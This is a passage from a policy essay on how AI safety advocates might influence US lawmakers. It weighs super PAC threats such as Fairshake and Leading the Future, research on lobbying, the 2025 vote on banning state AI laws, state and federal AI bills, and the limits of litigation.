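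Brown lost by about 206,000 votes, so Fairshake's money decided the race only if it gained a net vote for every $195 or less. That is close to the $200 that Sides and colleagues estimated for an average Senate race, but this was one of the most expensive Senate races ever, so each extra dollar was surely gaining fewer votes. Trump also won Ohio by 11 points that day, while Brown lost by less than four. Fairshake may have decided the result, but the state's swing to the Republicans is enough to explain it. Brown's defeat didn't decide who would chair the Banking Committee, because Republicans won 53 seats and would have controlled the Senate without Ohio.

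The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) may have been responsible for some of Fairshake's other victories. AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees also put money into 61 of the 65 congressional races Fairshake entered. Fairshake began spending against Representatives Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush less than two weeks before their primaries, a month or more after AIPAC's super PAC, which spent several times as much. Two people with knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that the group was following AIPAC's lead, and one thought it wanted headlines from near-certain wins.

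Fairshake denies this, and much of the overlap would be expected by chance. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates, enough to cover roughly three-quarters of the seats up for election. At that rate, a group choosing 65 races at random would have overlapped with AIPAC in about 50 of them.

### Did fear move the crypto votes?

The crypto industry did very well in Congress after these defeats. The table shows how many Democrats voted with the industry, because Republicans mostly supported it already.

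| Vote | Date | Democrats who voted with the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, overturn a regulator's rule on banks holding crypto | May 2024 | 11 |
| House, FIT21, a bill on how to regulate crypto markets | May 2024 | 71 |
| House, GENIUS Act, on dollar-backed tokens called stablecoins | July 2025 | 102 |
| House, Clarity Act, a successor to FIT21 | July 2025 | 78 |
| Senate, advance the Clarity Act | September 2026 | 0 |

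The Senate vote of May 2024 came two months after Porter's defeat. Diehl's hostile account, *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, lists the 11 members of the Democratic caucus who sided with the industry. Of the 16 caucus members running for re-election that year, 3 sided with it (Bob Casey, Jacky Rosen and Jon Tester), compared with 8 of the other 35. Senators facing voters were no more likely to side with crypto, unlike the Democrats in Bouton and colleagues' study of gun votes. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that Porter's defeat immediately frightened senators who were up for re-election.

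The two House votes on market rules make a better test, because Brown's defeat fell between them. Support among Democrats rose only from 71 to 78, although *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls 78 more than double the number expected. By the second vote, President Biden, who was skeptical of crypto, had left office, which freed some Democrats to vote yes, while Trump's crypto businesses gave others a reason to vote no. Fear of losing as Brown did may explain a handful of the 78 votes, but is unlikely to explain most of them.

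Ferguson and colleagues also tested what predicted House Democrats' votes on the 2025 bills. Margins of victory did not predict votes, though members who had won narrowly should have had the most to fear. Conservative Democrats were more likely to support the bills, and members from districts with more high-income households were more likely to support the GENIUS Act. Every additional $1,000 in crypto contributions was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act, so $100,000 would correspond to a rise in probability from 50% to about 55%.

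This pattern could come from rewards or from donors giving to members who already agree with them, and both explanations fit it better than fear does. The study can't rule out that the threat of a primary attack deters members, though, because a safe general-election margin doesn't protect them from one.

The crypto industry had other sources of support. Patrick McHenry, the Republican who led the House effort for FIT21, was retiring and did not face reelection. Fortune (2024) reported that House Democratic leaders decided not to press members to vote no after Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, sided with the industry. It also reported that Coinbase's advocacy group, Stand With Crypto, had nearly a million members, who had contacted Congress more than 200,000 times by email and phone. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Republicans who had delivered votes for the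 industry were complaining that Fairshake had not yet helped them in the midterms. These Republicans probably voted in the hope of being rewarded, not out of fear.

The Clarity Act's defeat in the Senate is the clearest evidence of the threat's limits. The bill needed 60 votes and failed 49 to 50. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, as did four Republicans, one of them for procedural reasons (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026)). The crypto industry had repeatedly threatened "an Ohio repeat", according to Davis-Diver's *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026). Yet Jon Ossoff of Georgia and Susan Collins of Maine voted no while in competitive races that would end seven weeks later.

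Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego also voted no, although Fairshake's affiliates had spent about $20 million helping to elect them in 2024. They don't face voters again until 2030, so they had little to fear yet, and gratitude wasn't enough to win their votes. Davis-Diver, a critic of the industry, concludes that most of its threats are empty. A narrower reading is that threats work on members who barely care about a bill, and by September 2026 Democrats cared a great deal (a higher C, in the terms above) because this one had become a vote on Trump's crypto dealings.

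### Fairshake in 2026

Days after the Clarity vote, Fairshake announced a $30 million campaign against Brown, who was running for Ohio's other Senate seat. Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, reports that Brown had softened his tone on crypto since his defeat, saying it had "a role, in our economy". This is one of the few visible cases of a politician adjusting to the threat, and the industry attacked him anyway. Other politicians could reasonably conclude that partial compliance won't protect them.

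The industry spent $64 million against Brown in all, and he won. He had lost two years earlier, when it spent less, so the national swing evidently mattered more than the money. He is now in the Senate, after crypto companies spent more than $100 million trying to defeat him.

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went toward backing losers.

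Results were better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the industry's $48.5 million went to winners. A threat to intervene in a primary is therefore still credible, but White argues that the PACs' leverage rests largely on lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which has now shrunk. A PAC's reputation can rise and fall quickly without much change in its ability to persuade voters. Fairshake's advertisements were probably about as persuasive in 2026 as in 2024, when politicians overestimated them.

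### Did Leading the Future scare legislators?

In April 2026, a supporter who had urged AI safety donors to give to Alex Bores explained Leading the Future's attacks on him as an attempt to copy the Porter campaign. On this account, the group did not need to lower Bores's chances, because he was already an underdog, with perhaps a 20% chance in October 2025. It could attack him, wait for the likely loss and take credit for it. The supporter thought the attacks had helped raise Bores's chances to 30%, but said that friends working on AI policy in Washington saw the strategy succeeding. The account also describes an effect that vote estimates don't capture, which is that politicians may avoid provoking attack advertisements even when they are likely to win, because the advertisements are unpleasant to endure.

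The evidence that legislators held back consists mostly of such second-hand reports. The public record suggests that they did not. Governor Kathy Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future named Bores as a target, although the final text differed from the bill the legislature had passed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia kept campaigning on AI after pressure from the White House. *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (Matt Sledge, The Intercept, 2026) reports that by October, rival candidates in some general-election races were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation.

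Leading the Future also shifted its position. After Bores lost, its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that it would support candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", which suggests that the group did not think it had frightened everyone.

A legislator who decides against introducing a bill leaves no record, so fear of defeat could be deterring bills without visible evidence. Researchers could look for this effect by counting the AI bills that state legislators sponsored before and after November 2025, and comparing members who planned to run for Congress with members who didn't. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

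### Making industry money a liability

Safety advocates and their populist allies can also try to make the industry's support hurt the candidates who receive it. A candidate can return a direct donation but cannot stop a super PAC from buying advertisements, so the strategy means asking candidates to denounce the money and telling voters about those who don't.

The backlash has to be large to outweigh the votes the spending gains. Suppose a super PAC spends $1 million on a two-candidate primary with 80,000 voters and gains 4,000 net votes, at the earlier estimate of $250 each. If 30% of voters, or 24,000 people, learn who paid, about 8% of them would have to switch to the other candidate to cancel the gain, since each switch is worth two net votes. That is a high rate for any political message. But press coverage can spread this one at little cost, and the industry's spending has diminishing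 returns, which may not be true of the scandal.

The crypto results offer some support. Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some progressives won Democratic primaries partly by attacking their opponents' crypto ties. Besides Juliana Stratton, two Democrats running for the House, La Shawn Ford in Illinois and Oliver Gilbert in Florida, won despite more than $2 million of crypto spending against each. White wrote at the time that this could be a backlash or just a sign that the industry had chosen strong opponents. Because of the national swing, the November results don't settle the question.

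Ties to an unpopular lobby or industry may not be enough to defeat a candidate. Public opinion has turned against AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, and its money has become an issue in many Democratic primaries. Yet The Intercept, which is critical of AIPAC, found that hundreds of candidates still took its donations and that most of its candidates still won. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore beat a primary challenger who had made Moore's refusal to oppose a huge data center a central issue.

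For AI safety advocates, the strategy is mainly defensive. It lowers h, the harm that officeholders expect from an industry attack, which makes it easier for those who already want to regulate to do so, but it gives others no reason to support safety testing. Publicizing the industry's failures also lowers h, and does so more cheaply because advocates don't have to persuade voters. If politicians learn that the attacks on Bores may have helped him, they will have less reason to fear the next threat.

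### Can the safety side threaten anyone?

Public First has mostly offered politicians rewards. The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, saw all ten of their targets lose, which is the sort of record that made politicians fear Fairshake. The swing explains most of those defeats, but a swing also explained Brown's in 2024, and politicians still credited Fairshake. Republicans in competitive seats may come to fear these groups more than their spending justifies. They would be most likely to respond on data centers and industry money, the groups' main complaints.

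In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten suggested a threat that would come more clearly from safety advocates. It argued that AIPAC's advantage is its many committed, fairly wealthy donors who give directly to candidates. Candidates prefer this money because they control it. If a thousand people worried about AI each gave the legal maximum of $7,000, they could direct $7 million, and a member of Congress would have to consider that it might go to a challenger. The threat depends on donors acting together and on members knowing in advance which vote would provoke them. The same post wrongly predicted that the industry's 2026 campaign would probably work as well as crypto's had.

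### The threat of a third party

A single-issue party can threaten a major party by taking its votes, even if it wins no seats. The usual example is the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted Britain to leave the European Union. It won 3% of the vote and no seats in the 2010 general election. By late 2012 it was polling around 10%, and Conservatives feared it would split their vote and hand seats to Labour. In January 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron promised a referendum on membership if the Conservatives won the next election. They won in 2015, and in 2016 the country voted to leave.

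Cameron faced pressure from his own party as well as from UKIP. In October 2011, 81 Conservative members of Parliament rebelled to support a referendum on EU membership, and they might have forced him to promise one even without UKIP. The promise didn't stop UKIP from growing. Its vote share rose to nearly 13% in 2015, though it won only one seat. Britain elects its Parliament by plurality, as the United States elects most of Congress, so this kind of threat is possible under plurality voting. But UKIP had the support of about one voter in ten, drew heavily on one party, and had already won seats in the European Parliament under proportional voting. Cameron could also commit his whole party to a policy, which no American party leader can do.

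Kuperman (2025), in *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US*, argues that an AI safety party could influence policy without winning elections. Kuperman points to Ross Perot, whose issues and voters the Republican Party later absorbed, and to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who dropped out in 2024 while polling at about 5%, endorsed Trump and later became health secretary. Kuperman also cites research in which Democrats' platforms became greener after Green candidates entered competitive races. But an AI safety party would start without Perot's fortune or Kennedy's famous name.

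Kuperman's cost estimate is too low. It puts the cost of winning 5% of the presidential vote at $90 million in a near-worst case, based on what past campaigns spent per percentage point. But some people vote for a minor party whatever it spends, so the average cost of past votes is weak evidence of what additional votes would cost. None of the minor candidates in Kuperman's data, which cover 2004 to 2024, got more than 3.3%.

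Under plurality voting, a safety party can also hurt its own cause. Suppose an AI safety party wins 2% of the vote in a close race, and 60% of its voters would otherwise have backed the Democrat, 20% the Republican and 20% nobody. The Democrat's margin falls by 0.8 points, which helps the Republican, whom fewer of the party's voters preferred. Kuperman acknowledges this problem and suggests that the party could withdraw in swing states in return for concessions. This works only if the major party believes that the safety party would otherwise stay in and let a worse candidate win. A commenter on the proposal worried that if one party adopted AI safety, the other would oppose it. Kuperman replied that this would still be better than both parties ignoring the issue. But gaining one party's support and the other's opposition would be a poor trade while a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

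In New York and Connecticut, a small party can avoid the spoiler problem by nominating a major party's candidate and having its votes counted on a separate line. An AI safety party could then show politicians exactly how many voters it had. But to keep its place on the ballot in New York, it would have to win at least 130,000 votes, or 2% of the vote if that is more, every two years. If 0.25% of the state's roughly eight million presidential voters chose it, it would get only 20,000.

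## What lobbying achieves

A group can also influence officeholders without threatening anyone's seat. Lobbyists ask legislators, their staff and agency officials for particular policies. AI safety groups were lobbying Congress before either side had an AI super PAC. Lobbyists' chances of success depend heavily on whether they want to change a policy or keep one, and AI safety advocates have tried to do both.

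### What lobbyists supply

A lobbyist first has to get a meeting, and members of Congress have little time. Much of the important work on a bill happens early, in drafting and in committee markup, when members amend the text. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that legislators mostly give access to people who bring electoral support or useful policy information.

Lobbyists also supply things that a small office cannot easily produce, such as a cost estimate, a lawyer's reading of a clause, or a count of how colleagues plan to vote. Sometimes they supply the text of a bill. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and gather support. Encode, the pro-regulation group, was a sponsor of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models.

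Lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that about 40% of the leading advocates on the issues it studied were government officials. One lobbyist described counting 223 House members against a policy, 131 for it and 81 undecided. Friendly members then tried to persuade the undecided ones, using arguments the lobbyist had helped tailor to each.

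### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They asked each lobbyist about the last federal issue they had worked on, which gave a fair sample of what lobbyists do, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing facilities. They followed the 98 issues for about four years.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that, by the end of their study, policy had not changed on about six in ten of the issues they followed. The side with more money, members or lobbyists won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the measure, which is close to chance. In their estimate, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

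Money may still matter despite these results. Groups spend more when their opponents do, so the two sides usually had similar resources, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Defenders of current policy had far more resources on seven of those 19 issues and kept the policy on six. Challengers had far more resources on the other twelve and got a change on five. A statistical model of all the issues shows a similar pattern after two years.

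| What differs | Chance that defenders keep current policy | Chance that challengers get some change |
|---|---|---|
| Resources compared with opponents, from low to high | 76% to 94% | 17% to 32% |
| President's administration, from not opposed to opposed | 88% to 29% | 24% to 6% |

The administration's position mattered more than money, but the administration took an active part in only about a third of the issues. The effect of money also faded, and after four years challengers with more resources were not measurably more likely to have succeeded.

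AI safety organizations are citizen groups by the study's definition, and citizen groups did reasonably well. When business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine times and the coalitions won seven. Business won nine of eleven times against labor unions.

*How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), from the transparency group Sunlight Foundation, offers a less reassuring reading, in which a few long-established groups get the policies they want even though total spending on the two sides of an issue cancels out. The sample could miss part of their influence, because a group that won its main demands years ago has little to lobby for except keeping them.

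Firms can also profit from lobbying that rarely changes policy. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) tracked 538 energy proposals through the Congress of 2007 and 2008, of which 45 (8.4%) became law. Lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points. If nobody else lobbied, a coalition would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points. But the average proposal was worth over $500 million to a coalition that cared about it, so 1.2 points were worth about $6 million. Kang estimates that the average return on lobbying spending was 137% to 152%.

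Companies report their total lobbying spending but not how much went to each proposal, so Kang estimates the split by assuming that firms spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. This assumption makes the estimated returns unlikely to show that lobbying was a waste of money. The small estimated effect on what becomes law is more useful to AI safety advocates, who don't profit from a bill and have to judge lobbying by how much it changes policy.

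Kang's data also show why the fate of a bill can be a poor measure of lobbying. One energy bill failed, but Congress put its solar tax credit into the 2008 bank bailout, which passed. Lobbyists often try to attach their provision to a bill that Congress has to pass.

Lobbying can have a much larger effect when a bill threatens powerful companies. The Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009 would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions. A study by the economist Ashwin Rode and emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. Strict rules for AI developers would resemble Waxman–Markey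 more than a typical energy proposal, because the companies facing the costs know who they are and have a lot to lose.

### Experiments with real legislators

Studies of lobbying records have trouble measuring influence because groups lobby and give money to politicians who already support them. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators a group contacts and what it tells them.

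*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) provides the best evidence that donations give people access to officials. In 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members, who wanted their representative to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. All of these members had given to political campaigns. The group emailed every office the same request, except that the emails to a random third of the offices called the members "local campaign donors" and the rest called them "local constituents".

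About half of the offices in each group agreed to some kind of meeting. But 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (8 of 64) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others (3 of 127). With so few of these offers, the true ratio is uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The email didn't say that anyone had given to that particular representative, so offices may value donors for what they could give next, including to an opponent.

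The meetings did not visibly change anyone's position. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to detect an effect, and the proportions were equal in the two groups. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no sign that donors got better treatment from US cities. But they tested this with public records requests, which officials are legally required to answer, while a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

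Getting in to see a legislator also doesn't guarantee influence. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In a Southern state, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators briefed a random selection of them in person on bills to help veterans. The legislators he briefed cosponsored 13.5% of the bills, compared with 16.3% for those who got no briefing. In three more experiments in a Northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent about 200 legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone did, with or without the research.

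When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings on veterans' bills, legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. But the staffer happened to get some of the more popular bills, and after adjusting for that, the gain was about four points, small enough to be chance. Stronger support comes from an earlier experiment in the same legislature, in which a staffer's briefings made legislators 60% more likely to back a bill.

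Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists arrived when the bills were nearly finished. Lobbying may matter more earlier, when someone decides which bills to take up and what to put in them, but none of these experiments tested that stage.

Messages from constituents have worked better than messages from lobbyists. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that Michigan legislators who received at least one phone call from a constituent were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support a bill. The effect did not depend on party or on how competitive the district was. *Writing Your Representatives*, an article for effective altruists, describes Bergan's earlier experiment in New Hampshire, where emails from volunteers, about three per legislator, raised votes for a bill by 20 points.

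These results are encouraging for a cause with few committed supporters. The 750 people in a House district who might put catastrophic risk first are too few to decide most elections, but a handful of them could easily match the New Hampshire campaign. It is doubtful that Congress would respond the same way, since its members hear from far more people than state legislators do. Messages that are easy to send may also have lost their influence. In a survey of state legislators, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* found that sending more messages made no difference on prominent issues and hurt the sender's case on obscure ones. Legislators seemed to care more about whether they trusted the source.

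### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

A federal bill usually has to get through a committee in each chamber, win a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature. Its chance of becoming law is the product of its chances at each stage:

**P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

Suppose a bill must pass five stages and has a 70% chance at each, so its overall chance is about 17%. If supporters raise the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 22%. If opponents instead halve the chance at one stage, the overall chance falls to about 8%. Opponents can also choose the stage where they have the best contacts, because the bill has to pass all five.

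Opponents of change are also more united than its supporters. Baumgartner and colleagues found that people defending current policy almost always formed a single side, while those seeking change were split into rival camps on 22 of the 98 issues. Supporters can also overestimate a proposal's chances, because few people worry enough to oppose it until it looks likely to pass.

By June 2026, unions had helped to defeat bills restricting data centers in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, although most voters would probably have supported restrictions.

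The AI industry has the advantage in federal fights over safety rules for developers, because current federal law requires little of them and the companies can win by blocking bills. AI safety advocates have the same advantage when companies want a single light federal standard to replace state laws. States can already regulate AI, so the companies have to get Congress to act, and advocates can win by stopping them.

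### The vote of 99 to 1

Advocates won their clearest federal victory in a fight of this second kind. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years through a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Removing the ban also took only a simple majority, so four Republicans voting with every Democrat would have been enough.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the last few days of the fight. Republican governors and state senators spoke out against the ban. Then Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort for the ban. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses.

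That night, the legal research group LawAI produced an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted. The next day, advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders. Two prominent Trump allies, Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, reportedly called Blackburn's office to argue against the deal, and Davis says he also urged Trump not to endorse it. Blackburn withdrew from the deal late that day. Cruz saw that the ban would fail and supported removing it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

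The lopsided vote therefore greatly overstates opposition to the ban. The result might have been different if Blackburn had kept to the deal. The day before the vote, Transformer's editor had publicly asked why AI safety groups kept losing.

The newsletter Transformer gives a lot of credit to the coalition that Encode, LawAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to build, but it calls the result a win for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year ban on state safety rules as long as the exemptions worked. Transformer suggests that a ban covering only rules on extreme risks would probably have passed. That is a guess, but it fits the sequence of events, and many of the groups that fought the ban cared mainly about harms to children and other immediate harms.

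The vote is also some of the best evidence that expert information can matter, despite the null results in state legislatures. LawAI told Blackburn, while she could still back out, that the text would fail to achieve her goals, so it didn't have to change the goals themselves. None of this relied on AI super PACs, which did not exist yet.

### State laws

Advocates have also helped pass new laws, mostly in states where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It is narrower than SB 1047, which would also have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

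New York's RAISE Act lost some of its force at the same stage, when it reached the governor. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) describes "fierce opposition from the tech industry" to the bill.

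Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's law. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and created an oversight office. Lobbying probably explains some of the changes, but even without it Hochul had reason to want the two states' rules to match.

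Both states therefore started with bills that would have restricted what developers could do and ended up with disclosure rules. Those rules still gave advocates something to build on. By June 2026, Illinois had passed SB 315, which goes further by requiring outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, would end this process, so safety groups fight hard over it.

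### The federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. It would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, $100 million a year. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The draft didn't require companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

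In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. Safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it. Anton Leicht argued for accepting the trade because it would start building federal oversight immediately, and waiting for a better bill could lose time. Opponents worried that states would no longer be able to strengthen their rules, while Congress had yet to pass any.

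The disagreement probably made little difference, because the advocates with the most at stake didn't have a vote on the bill. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and Republican leaders were skeptical too.

After the election, the terms improved for the safety side. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

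| Proposal | Main backer or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

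The change is more likely due to the Democrats' victory than to better lobbying. But a bill still needs some Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans could demand preemption in return. Baumgartner and colleagues' figures suggest that challengers have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting some change within two years if the administration doesn't resist, and about a one-in-seventeen chance if it does. AI is far more prominent than most of the issues they studied, but prominence did not make change much more likely in their sample.

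The Trump administration was divided over AI policy in 2026. In June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models. Transformer describes it as a win for the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director over David Sacks, an adviser who had tried to stop it. Allies this senior help a lobbyist more than a larger budget would.

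### Lobbying budgets

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter of 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI both spent record amounts, so later figures are probably higher.

AI safety nonprofits almost certainly spend much less. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, the average corporation reported spending about $1 million, and the average citizen group less than a fifth of that. Anthropic, which shares some of the safety groups' aims, spent about a tenth of the four companies' total, but some of that went to lobbying for its own business. Federal reports leave out the cost of getting citizens to contact Congress, which can be a large part of what a nonprofit does.

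The gap in lobbying is wider than the gap in election spending, where the safety and populist side outspent the industry in 2026. In late 2025, Anthropic was spending about $4 million a year on lobbying. The $19.4 million that outside groups spent to support Alex Bores in a single primary would have paid for nearly five years of lobbying at that rate, or about ten months of Meta's lobbying.

More lobbying money would not necessarily have bought proportionally more influence. The best lobbyists and former officials are few, and an office that has already heard a group's case gains little from hearing it again. But a small nonprofit is far from reaching these limits. A few more lawyers who can find a flaw in a bill overnight could help it more than another round of television advertisements.

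### How an electoral threat helps a lobbyist

Electoral work and lobbying can also make each other more effective. The experiment with CREDO Action suggests that known donors get to meet more senior people, and an office has more reason to listen if it thinks a group could fund a challenger. Lobbyists can in turn make an electoral threat more precise.

In the earlier example of deterrence, a group that could afford five attacks, each taking four points from its target, threatened its 100 opponents with an expected loss of only 0.2 points each. If lobbyists know which ten members will decide a vote, the group can make clear that it will aim its five attacks at whichever of those ten vote no. Even if all ten vote no, each faces a 50% risk of attack and an expected loss of two points, ten times as much as before. If only five vote no, each can expect to lose four points.

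Federal bribery law forbids offering a contribution in explicit exchange for a vote, so groups usually announce in advance which votes they will score and let members infer that their support depends on those votes. An electoral threat can also make legislators trust a lobbyist less. Legislators seem to discount information from people with an interest in the outcome, and a Republican office that sees Public First as a Democratic group may also doubt its legal analysis. Having one organization provide expertise and another run campaigns can reduce this problem, but only if offices believe the two are separate.

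Rewards carry less risk of this kind. Public First's Tennessee advertisements for Blackburn's bills showed other Republicans that a member who broke with the party's leaders on AI would get some help afterwards. The advertisements could not have influenced the 2025 vote, but they may make the next undecided senator easier to lobby.

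## What litigation achieves

Elections and lobbying work only if they win over enough officeholders. A lawsuit needs one plaintiff and one judge, so a cause with few committed voters can still win in court. But the plaintiff's claim has to fit existing law, which is poorly suited to the harm that AI safety advocates most want to prevent.

### What a lawsuit needs

In federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would help fix. Fear of a future injury usually isn't enough. In 2013, the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who believed the government would intercept their calls, because they couldn't show the harm was "certainly impending". State courts can apply looser rules, which is one reason people who sue AI companies often prefer them.

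The defendant must also have broken a legal duty. Companies must take reasonable care not to hurt people, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But companies generally have no duty to prevent someone else's crime. OpenAI relies on this rule in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also invokes free speech. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack, was still contesting that defense in October 2026 (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

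Finally, a judge must be able to order a remedy. In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government over climate change. An appeals court accepted that climate change had injured some of them, but dismissed the case because judges could not design and supervise a national energy plan.

Someone who fears that a future AI system will help terrorists build a biological weapon would struggle to meet any of these requirements. Nobody has suffered the injury yet, nobody knows which company's model would be involved, and "make the model safe" is too vague for a court order. Survivors of a catastrophe could easily prove injury, but their lawsuit would come too late to prevent it.

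Courts can act before harm occurs when the danger is specific. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her lawyer said the judge acted in less than one business day, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes the resulting order. The case involved one potential victim, one account and a simple remedy.

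### Tobacco, guns and climate

Smokers sued cigarette companies for four decades and won essentially nothing, because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994, Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. That objection did not apply to the state, and most other states soon brought similar suits. In November 1998, 46 states settled for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, and published millions of internal documents.

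The companies then raised prices by 45 cents a pack. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, although higher taxes and anti-smoking campaigns also contributed. The settlement could not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. An earlier version would have done so, but it needed a new law and failed in the Senate. Congress passed such a law in 2009.

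Gun-rights advocates used the courts to overturn Washington, D.C.'s 1976 handgun ban, which their committed voters had not persuaded Congress to repeal. The House voted for repeal in 2004, but the Senate never took up the bill. Three libertarian lawyers had meanwhile recruited six residents to challenge the ban. An appeals court found that only one of them, Dick Heller, had standing to sue, because the city had refused to register his handgun. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled for him by 5 votes to 4, holding that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a gun at home.

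Elections still mattered, because President George W. Bush appointed two of the five justices in the majority after winning re-election with the NRA's endorsement. The ruling also left most gun laws in place. The law professors Eric Ruben and Joseph Blocher examined more than a thousand later challenges and found that only about 9% succeeded.

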